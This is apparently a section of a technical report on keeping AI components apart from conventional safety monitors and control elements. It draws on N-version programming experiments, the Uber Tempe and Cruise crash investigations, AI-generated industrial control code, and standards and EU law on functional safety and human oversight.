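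The best-known evidence on shared mistakes comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the machine uses the majority's answer, works best if this assumption holds.

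Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, all from the same specification. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult textbooks but not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

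Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Two of the programs, numbers 8 and 20, show what this does to a reliability calculation. They came from different universities.

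- Program 8 failed on 323 inputs, a probability of 3.23 × 10⁻⁴.
- Program 20 failed on 936 inputs, a probability of 9.36 × 10⁻⁴.
- Multiplying the two gives 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.3 joint failures in a million inputs.
- They actually failed together 323 times.

Whenever program 8 failed on an input, program 20 failed on it too. Adding program 20 to program 8 would therefore not have helped a machine that needed only one correct answer, and multiplying their failure rates gives a joint failure rate about 1,000 times too low. This pair is extreme, and many others never failed together, but a designer can't tell in advance which kind they have.

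Two programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because the same inputs are hard for both. Suppose the shuttle's network and a camera-based monitor each miss 1 obstacle in 20 in fog and 1 in 2,000 in clear weather, and that their misses are independent within each type of weather. Both then miss 1 in 400 of the obstacles in fog. If 1% of obstacles appear in fog, fog alone causes both to miss 1 in 40,000 of all obstacles. That is about 25 times the rate of 1 in a million found by multiplying their overall miss rates, which are each about 1 in 1,000.

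In the experiment, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact mathematics but can give different answers when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson blame the students' grasp of numerical analysis rather than the specification.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result covers one application and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence model predicts, but they do not conclude that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done.

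In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

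Using different languages or AI companies did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was that many programs tested whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by using the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

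Majority voting still helped by removing most of the mistakes that individual programs made, but it did not remove the one that several programs shared. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But 5,452 of the 17,296 possible groups still failed, about 416 times each on average.

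Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend diverse components and safety monitors, but advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent. They suggest using experiments, where possible, to estimate how correlated failures are.

Showing that two channels fail together less than once in 100 million demands would take about 300 million tests. Butler and Finelli therefore conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming the channels fail independently when failure rates are very low. Arguing that the simple channel is "possibly perfect" avoids that assumption but still requires an allowance for shared causes of failure.

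A designer can also compare the outputs of two programs and treat any disagreement as a fault. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. It didn't need to determine which program was right, because red was safe either way. This comparison can detect an error even when both programs are wrong, but not when they give the same wrong answer.

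### Missed objects and false alarms

A monitor can check a speed command against a limit, but it has no such reference for a report that the road is clear. It can detect that the network has missed a pedestrian only if it has other evidence that the pedestrian is there. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that some vision systems may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety.

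One source of evidence is a different sensor, but the designer then has to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 obstacle in 100, and each gives a false alarm every ten hours. If either can apply the brakes, the shuttle hits an obstacle only when both miss it, which happens once in 10,000 obstacles if the misses are independent. But the shuttle also brakes for nothing every five hours. If both have to agree, false alarms become rare, but the shuttle misses about 1 obstacle in 50. Changing the rule only exchanges one type of error for the other, so reducing both requires better sensors or software.

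The monitor can also check whether the network's reports are consistent over time. If the network detects a pedestrian in nine frames but not in the tenth, and there is nothing to hide behind, the pedestrian is probably still there. The monitor can keep the pedestrian's last position for a few cycles and have the shuttle slow down. This doesn't help if the network never detected the pedestrian, because its reports are then consistent but wrong.

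A designer can also add a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which scores how much an image, or the network's internal response to it, differs from the training data. A high score might indicate snow on the lens or a type of vehicle missing from the training data. But the network doesn't necessarily get unfamiliar images wrong. It might handle an oddly painted van correctly and then miss a pedestrian in an ordinary street scene.

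Because errors are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the shuttle's network is wrong in one frame in 10,000 over an eight-hour day, and the detector flags 90% of the wrong frames and 1% of the correct ones:

| | Frames | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 29 | 26 |
| Network right | 287,971 | 2,880 |

More than 99% of the alarms are false. If each one triggered the brakes, the shuttle would brake for no reason every ten seconds. The designer could require several alarms in a row, but the shuttle would travel another half metre during each extra frame. This requirement may also remove fewer false alarms than expected, because an oddly painted van stays in view for many frames and can trigger an alarm in each. A gentler response, such as reducing speed while the alarm lasts, makes false alarms less disruptive but gives less protection when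 the alarm is real.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, including one for a monitor with three guards, which cover the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In the shuttle, the guards might check the weather, the camera's condition and the commanded braking. All three checks could pass while the network misses a pedestrian on a sunny day. The templates therefore also include "defeaters", specific reasons why a safety claim might be wrong, which engineers have to address.

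### The Uber crash in Tempe

A system can detect an object and still fail to act on it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own developmental driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The design was not a single network inside a conventional control element, but it also had to turn the output of its perception software into braking commands. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when it detected her:

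| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
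| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

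The system predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but it stopped using those positions whenever it changed the type. The woman was walking steadily across the road, yet after each change the system treated her as a new object with no known movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

This used up the time in which the car could have stopped normally. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision. It could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the system's own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. A simple rule that tracked any solid object without classifying it might have detected the danger by then, though it would also have had to ignore many harmless objects beside the road.

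When the system recognised the emergency, it began a one-second delay that Uber had programmed, called action suppression. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began, and the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres before the delay ended.

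After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely within its limits, which included a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², and not just to make a collision less severe. Police estimated that the car could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road, so it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, not counting any delay in the brakes. Full braking at 1.2 seconds might not have prevented the collision, but the impact would have been far slower.

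Volvo had equipped the SUV with automatic emergency braking, which could have served as a separate protective function, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between braking commands from two sources.

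Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, usually by slowing enough for her to get past, and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and it tested the system near the 43 mph (69 km/h) upper limit specified for Volvo's pedestrian protection. The results are probably optimistic, but they support the NTSB's finding that disabling the braking system without fully replacing it removed a layer of safety.

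That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for removing a second operator from its test cars and rarely checking whether the remaining one was watching the road.

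According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a scenario its engineers already knew. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

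The general defence is to test the connections between the parts as thoroughly as the parts. Engineers can feed the control element a steady series of positions with changing labels, send two braking commands at once, or delay a report, and then check what reaches the brakes. These tests can find mistakes that don't depend on the particular scene, such as losing earlier positions. They are less likely to expose an assumption that nobody has questioned, such as that people cross only at crosswalks.

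### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Five years later, a driverless Cruise taxi caused serious injuries by moving when it should have stayed still. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of the taxi, which also hit her. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi stopped but then tried to pull over with the woman trapped beneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

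Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But the taxi misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull over. Exponent also identified errors about the woman's location, the part of the taxi that had hit her and the taxi's own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The public version of the analysis is redacted (Koopman, 2024), so outsiders can't check all the technical evidence.

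In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software. According to Cruise's description of the defect, recorded by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the car could try to pull over after some collisions when it should have remained stationary. Pulling over after a minor collision is often sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane might cause another one. But the decision depended on the same machine's assessment of what had just happened, and a collision can be an unusual situation for its sensors.

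A designer can make the choice less dependent on a correct classification by comparing the harm each error could cause. Suppose that staying in the lane until help arrives carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a serious second collision, and that moving would almost certainly cause serious injury if somebody were trapped under the car. Moving is then safer only if the probability that somebody is trapped is below about 1 in 10,000. After a collision near a pedestrian, the car would need strong evidence that the road beneath it was clear, and roof-mounted sensors are poorly placed to provide it.

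This suggests that a driverless car should stay where it is after a collision unless it has positive evidence that moving is safe. That rule can also be wrong, because a car that stops on a level crossing or catches fire may need to move immediately. In less urgent cases, a remote operator could decide, but only with a view of the area around and beneath the car. The protection system on the TCV tokamak also misidentified an event when it treated a controlled shutdown as a disruption. In both machines, the protective response was reasonable for the event the software had identified.

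### Exceptions that accumulate

Engineers often respond to accidents and false alarms by adding rules to the control element. Suppose the shuttle keeps braking for steam from a manhole, so an engineer adds a rule to ignore faint objects that appear in only one frame. Later, another engineer finds that the camera sometimes restarts while the shuttle is moving, and adds a rule to discard all frames from before a restart. Each rule is reasonable, but together they can delay the response to a real pedestrian. If the pedestrian is faint in the image and the camera restarts, the control element treats the next sighting as the first and ignores it.

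Ten exceptions that can each be active or inactive produce 1,024 combinations, and 20 produce more than a million. Many will be impossible or harmless, but engineers need a reason to exclude them from testing. Timing makes testing harder, because the result may depend on which exception became active first.

Uber's action suppression was an exception of this kind. It was meant to prevent unnecessary braking, but it also delayed necessary braking. One of the repairs added more conditions. When Uber's system and Volvo's emergency braking both issued commands, the new software chose between them depending on the circumstances. This was better than switching off Volvo's system, but engineers then had to show that the software chose correctly in each case.

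Even a small control element can contain serious mistakes. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had at most about 1,000 lines, and all had passed 200 tests, yet investigators found 45 faults across them. An engineer who wants to call the control element simple therefore has to keep it small enough to analyse thoroughly, and repeat that analysis as it changes.

The usual defence is to keep only the essential safety rules in the trusted control element and move the rest outside it. In the shuttle, rules about smooth braking or the best route can go into untrusted software, because the control element can still stop the vehicle if they are wrong. A rule that suppresses false alarms is harder to move, because it works by preventing the control element from braking, and software that can do that must itself be trustworthy. If the designer leaves the rule out, the shuttle will sometimes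 stop for steam. The designer may have to accept some of those stops to keep the control element simple enough to assure.

### Control logic written by AI

In all the systems so far, people write the control element. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI agent should write it. Factories usually run their machines with programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors, run a program and set outputs. Engineers normally write and test that program. The proposed agent would interpret a description of the task, generate the control program, install it and change it when the requirements change.

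Liu and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a small sorting system. They described the control logic and wiring to an agent based on the language model DeepSeek V4. The agent wrote a program and installed it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. In one version, a robot arm was supposed to move every product from a conveyor to the same place. In the other, a camera and a vision model identified the product first. The agent completed both tasks without further human help.

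In the demonstration, three coloured lights stood in for the conveyor motor, the product sensor and the robot arm. It shows that an agent can turn a written description into a working program for a simple sequence. It is weaker evidence that an agent can work out safe control logic for itself, because the researchers supplied that logic in words. Lights also have no momentum and can't injure anyone, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the program stops a heavy machine too late.

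Liu and colleagues reject direct real-time control by AI as too risky. In their design, the AI writes the program beforehand and "actuators remain governed by deterministic logic", which they say ensures safe and predictable operation. Deterministic logic always gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state. This makes a program easier to test, but not necessarily correct. If the AI writes a rule that restarts a conveyor while somebody is clearing a jam, the program will follow that rule every time.

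The proposal keeps the language model outside the control cycle while the machine is running, so a slow or strange answer can't directly move the arm. But the model now determines what the control element does, so its mistakes can enter the part of the system that was supposed to limit the effects of mistakes by AI components, such as the vision model in the sorting example.

If the same agent wrote the control program, the monitor and the tests, it could misread a requirement the same way in all three. Asking another AI to write the monitor would not necessarily solve this. Ron and colleagues found that programs written by different companies' agents shared mistakes. Passing a short series of tests was also weak evidence of correctness, since 21 of the 48 programs that passed all 200 tests failed at least once in the longer campaign.

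Generated programs have an important advantage over neural networks in a control loop. A program is finished before it runs, so engineers can first read it, test it and sometimes prove properties of it. Liu and colleagues suggest translating generated programs into formal models that include timing, then checking whether the program can reach a forbidden state or miss a deadline. For the conveyor, this check might prove that the motor can never run while the guard is open.

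People would need to define the forbidden states separately from the agent and prevent it from changing them or installing a program that had not passed the check. A hard-wired switch that cuts the motor's power when the guard opens would provide protection that doesn't depend on the generated program.

Frequent changes would make these checks harder to maintain. Liu and colleagues want the agent to keep regenerating the control program as requirements change, and to keep improving its own skills. Each new program would have to pass the checks again. Automatic checks could keep up for properties that engineers have already written down. But if a change introduced a new hazard, such as a faster arm that can reach a walkway, somebody would first have to notice it and add a requirement.

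## What do standards and laws ask for?

Standards and laws generally let a manufacturer use separation in a safety argument if it shows that the parts are independent and that the conventional part can handle the hazard. Few AI-specific rules are binding yet. The older functional safety standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

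### Independence in the older standards

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries. Both distinguish the system that runs the machine from the systems that protect people when something goes wrong.

Under IEC 61508, a manufacturer can treat the ordinary control system as not safety-related, and so avoid most of the standard's requirements for it, on four conditions:

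1. Operating records, reliability analysis or similar evidence supports the claimed rate of dangerous failures.
2. The claimed rate is no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour.
3. The engineers have identified the foreseeable dangerous failures and allowed for them in the protective systems.
4. The control system is separate from the protective systems and independent of them.

An AI controller could replace the ordinary control system here. Under the second condition, the lowest dangerous failure rate a manufacturer could then claim for it is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure in 100,000 hours. If the protective system fails on one demand in 1,000, and the two fail independently, there is an accident about once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 shuttles could support the 10⁻⁵ figure at 95% confidence by driving 3,000 hours each without a dangerous failure. To claim a lower rate, a manufacturer would have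 to develop the AI controller itself as a safety system.

IEC 61511 is more specific about independence: engineers have to assess physical separation, diversity and common causes of failure, both among the protective systems and between them and the control system. Shared sensors are a particular concern. If one lidar both set the shuttle's normal speed and triggered its emergency stop, a single fault could create a danger and disable the protection against it. IEC 61511 permits such sharing only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is still acceptable.

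These rules help when the AI is outside the protective system but offer little guidance when it is inside. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called TR 5469, notes that established functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance rather than requirements. It may still matter in a dispute. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) points out that courts treat IEC documents as a guide to professional practice whether or not they contain requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted TR 5469 unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

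The document classifies each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which describes how the AI relates to the safety function. The safety function keeps the machine in a safe state or brings it to one.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-relevant system, and can make automated decisions | The network's reports alone determine when to brake for an obstacle |
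| A2 | Part of that system, without automated decisions | A network checks the camera for dirt and alerts a technician |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes the emergency braking code |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | An AI tool helps to write a fault display for technicians |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The network sets the speed, and a separate lidar can stop the shuttle |
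| D | Outside the safety function, and segregated and controlled so that it has no effect on it | A network in its own partition counts passengers |

The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the AI. They can develop and review a Class I component using existing functional safety standards. Class II components need additional methods, such as extra testing. No known methods are sufficient for Class III. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

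The requirements depend on both classifications. At levels A1 to C, a Class II component needs an additional set of requirements, and according to TR 5469, no adequate set is known for Class III. At level D, existing risk-reduction methods apply to every class. Separation can therefore allow engineers to use an AI component that they have no accepted way to assure.

Moving the software into a separate partition isn't enough to lower its level. Suppose the shuttle's obstacle network starts at level A1 and engineers move it into its own virtual machine. The control element still brakes only when the network reports an obstacle, so the network remains at A1. If they add a lidar that can stop the shuttle for anything solid in its path, the network no longer has to prevent those collisions and could move to level C. But if the shuttle also relies on the network to slow down for a child on the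 pavement, which the lidar can't do, the network is still at A1 for that hazard. Engineers should therefore assign the level separately for each hazard.

TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. An AI controller with an independent emergency stop fits this example, because the AI's mistakes trigger the stop. To argue for level D instead, engineers would at least have to limit how many extra stops the AI can cause.

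The difference also affects whether an AI system may keep learning in operation. TR 5469 allows this only at level D. Winther and Fredriksen argued that an AI controller could keep learning if the plant had an independent safety function. On the reading above, that controller would be at level C, so it would have to stop learning before it went into service.

### Three architectural patterns

TR 5469 describes three ways to build a safer system around an AI component. Designers can combine them or use one alone:

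- **Backup.** A detector notices unsafe behaviour and switches to a controller built without AI, or to a simple action such as cutting the power. Simplex is a design of this kind.
- **Supervision with constraints.** A supervisor keeps the AI's commands within safe limits, as a clamp or safety filter does.
- **Redundancy.** Several AI components produce an output, and a voter or similar function combines them.

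TR 5469 warns that tight limits can leave the AI so little freedom that the machine behaves as if the limiter were in control, which defeats the purpose of using AI. Limits based only on the current input are usually unsuitable for a machine with momentum, and TR 5469 suggests barrier functions instead. A monitor may itself use AI, but the designers then have to justify its independence from the component it monitors.

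TR 5469 recommends that redundant components differ in training data, labelling rules, sensors, hardware and development teams. This should reduce shared mistakes, but the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that programs from different AI companies can still fail on the same inputs.

A person can also act as the supervisor, but may make things worse. In one example from TR 5469, an automated car drives slowly because the road is icy. The driver can't see the ice, doesn't understand why the car is going slowly, and takes over.

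### A hydrogen leak forecaster

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a design that shows how engineers might apply the classification. The design is for a ship taking on compressed hydrogen, which can burn once it makes up about 4% of the air. When the sensors detect that level, an emergency shutdown built without AI automatically closes the valves.

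The AI system is meant to warn operators earlier. Seven small neural networks estimate a leak's size from its first ten seconds, and a statistical model then forecasts how the gas will spread. A rule-based guard checks the sensor data, and another component flags unfamiliar inputs. The system can recommend more ventilation or slower fuelling, but only an operator can act on the recommendation. If the forecast is wrong, the emergency shutdown should still work.

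Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at level D, which they describe as their own interpretation. Level C may fit better, because the forecast is meant to let operators prevent emergency shutdowns and so changes how often the safety system has to act. The choice matters because Flehmig and colleagues note that level D would allow the models to update during operation.

The AI also uses copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings, so a sensor that reads too low could both distort the AI's forecast and delay the shutdown. The AI doesn't cause that failure, but it can't compensate for it. Engineers would also have to show that the connection copying the data can't disturb the shutdown system.

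The researchers tested the models on data from a 5.8-metre channel because they knew of no open dataset from a ship. Given the true size of the leak, the forecast was off by an average of 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen. When it used the networks' estimate of the size, as it would on a ship, the average error rose to 2.5 points. That is large compared with a threshold of 4%, although the average includes readings far above the threshold, and the error near 4% may be smaller. The architecture limits the harm from a bad forecast, but to judge whether the forecast is useful, an operator would want to know how often the system warns in time and how often it gives false alarms.

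### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 misdescribes some AI systems. The wording he quotes describes a model that holds knowledge about the world and an ordinary algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. He compares the model to an oracle that answers questions. The description fits the shuttle's obstacle network fairly well, since the network only reports what is in the road.

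Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, in which a neural network helps control a machine and may keep adjusting itself. NASA tested this on a modified F-15 fighter in the early 2000s, partly to help pilots fly with damaged control surfaces. The network's output affects the aircraft's movement, which changes the next sensor readings and therefore the network's next output. Because the network produces commands rather than predictions, a wrong output can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 doesn't adequately address the safety of such controllers.

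Part of this criticism depends on wording that has changed. Ladkin's quotations don't match the published text, so he was probably working from a draft. The published version refers to a model and its parameters, and it discusses limits on an AI controller's commands. He also compares adaptive control only with systems that output predictions, but the draft gave those only as one example. The published version still notes that its main diagram leaves out feedback loops, so his broader objection applies to it too.

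The objection matters most for machines like the laboratory pendulum and the TCV tokamak, where the network's commands determine much of what it measures next. Engineers can't assess such a network by checking its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Ladkin adds that any safety function has to sit between the adaptive controller and the actuators, where an external control element would go.

### The planned successor

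ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, to follow the technical report TR 5469. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements. The project description for Part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect against a system using AI. Manufacturers would use Part 1 with existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects.

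Part 3 of TS 22440 will contain examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to its project entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a standard under development. A manufacturer can use the drafts to prepare, but can't yet claim to comply with a finished specification. Even after publication, TS 22440 will be voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires it.

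### Aviation

ASTM F3269, a voluntary practice, most directly supports separating the control element from the AI system. It lets an aircraft use a complex function that engineers can't fully assure, and most of the evidence then concerns the monitor, switch and recovery function around it. An aviation authority still decides whether this approach is sufficient for a particular aircraft.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more evidence about the AI itself. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, combines learning assurance with explainability, human factors and safety risk mitigation. Mitigation can include a monitor and a conventional backup, especially where engineers can't fully explain the model. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications and means of compliance in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which is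 also non-binding.

Suppose a network finds the runway in camera images and a monitor compares the result with satellite navigation. Under ASTM's approach, engineers would concentrate on proving that the monitor catches dangerous errors and that the aircraft can abandon the landing in time. EASA would also ask whether the training images included rain, darkness and unusual runway markings, and how the developers tested the network on images that were not used in training.

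EASA's approach costs more, but it should also make abandoned landings rarer, and each of those carries some risk.

### When European law treats AI as a safety component

The AI Act became law in 2024 and applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that certain EU safety laws require an independent body to assess, or a safety component of such a product. The Act also lists some high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

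Amendments to the Act that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The definitions below come from the 2024 text, so a manufacturer classifying a product should check them against the amended version.

Under the 2024 definition, a safety component either fulfils a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. The second condition could cover an AI component that nobody designed as a safety device. For example, if the shuttle's obstacle network only chose a comfortable speed, but a wrong choice could cause a collision, the network could still count as a safety component even if it were called a comfort feature.

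Separation might change whether the network meets the 2024 definition. If a lidar reliably stops the vehicle whenever the network is wrong, the manufacturer could argue that a failure of the network doesn't endanger anyone. An authority could reply that the network's failure creates the danger and the lidar only reduces it. The definition doesn't specify whether to judge the component with or without its backup.

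The Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to aircraft or to road vehicles such as the public-road shuttle, because the Act leaves most detailed requirements for them to the laws for those sectors. A similar driverless vehicle that carries pallets inside a factory would normally count as machinery.

#### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation is also binding law and applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. The component must be intended for a safety function and sold separately. Its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A person-detection unit sold as an add-on for factory vehicles could qualify.

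The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whether the manufacturer sells them separately or builds them into a machine. If the pallet vehicle's network controls when it stops for a person, this rule may apply. If a conventional laser scanner triggers the stop and the network only plans routes, the manufacturer has a good argument that the rule doesn't apply. It is less clear whether a network that stopped learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

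The regulation's other requirements still apply after separation. For example, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space. An external control element could enforce that limit by stopping the pallet vehicle at the edge of its permitted area.

During the 2026 negotiations, legislators disagreed about whether AI in machinery should come directly under the AI Act or only under machinery law. Manufacturers should therefore not rely on the 2024 text to determine which of the Act's duties apply to them.

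#### Is the control element part of the AI system?

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the definition excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

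A conventional control element on its own would probably fall outside the definition, because programmers wrote its rules. But a manufacturer may sell the network and the control element together as one driving system, which does infer outputs from its inputs. Under the guidelines, an AI system contains hardware and software besides the model, but they don't provide a clear test for where one system ends and another begins in a product like this.

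The legal boundary of the AI system affects what the manufacturer has to document and assess as part of it. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and allows manufacturers to achieve this through backup and fail-safe plans. A manufacturer who relies on the control element for robustness would have to explain how it works, even if the boundary included only the network.

The guidelines don't settle whether the exclusion for rules that people define covers control programs written by AI. Liu and colleagues' agent, for example, generates ordinary rules, and the finished program makes no inferences of its own. But people didn't write those rules.

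### Human oversight

The AI Act also requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and halt it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. These duties are binding, but they take effect on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk requirements.

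Under the Act, an external control element can provide the means to interrupt the AI, but the overseer must be a natural person. This requirement is stricter than TS 8200, which allows a program to be the only controller. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the Act doesn't require a person to approve every command. For the pallet vehicle, a supervisor with a clear status display and a stop button that bypasses the network's computer could oversee the work while the control element checks each control cycle.
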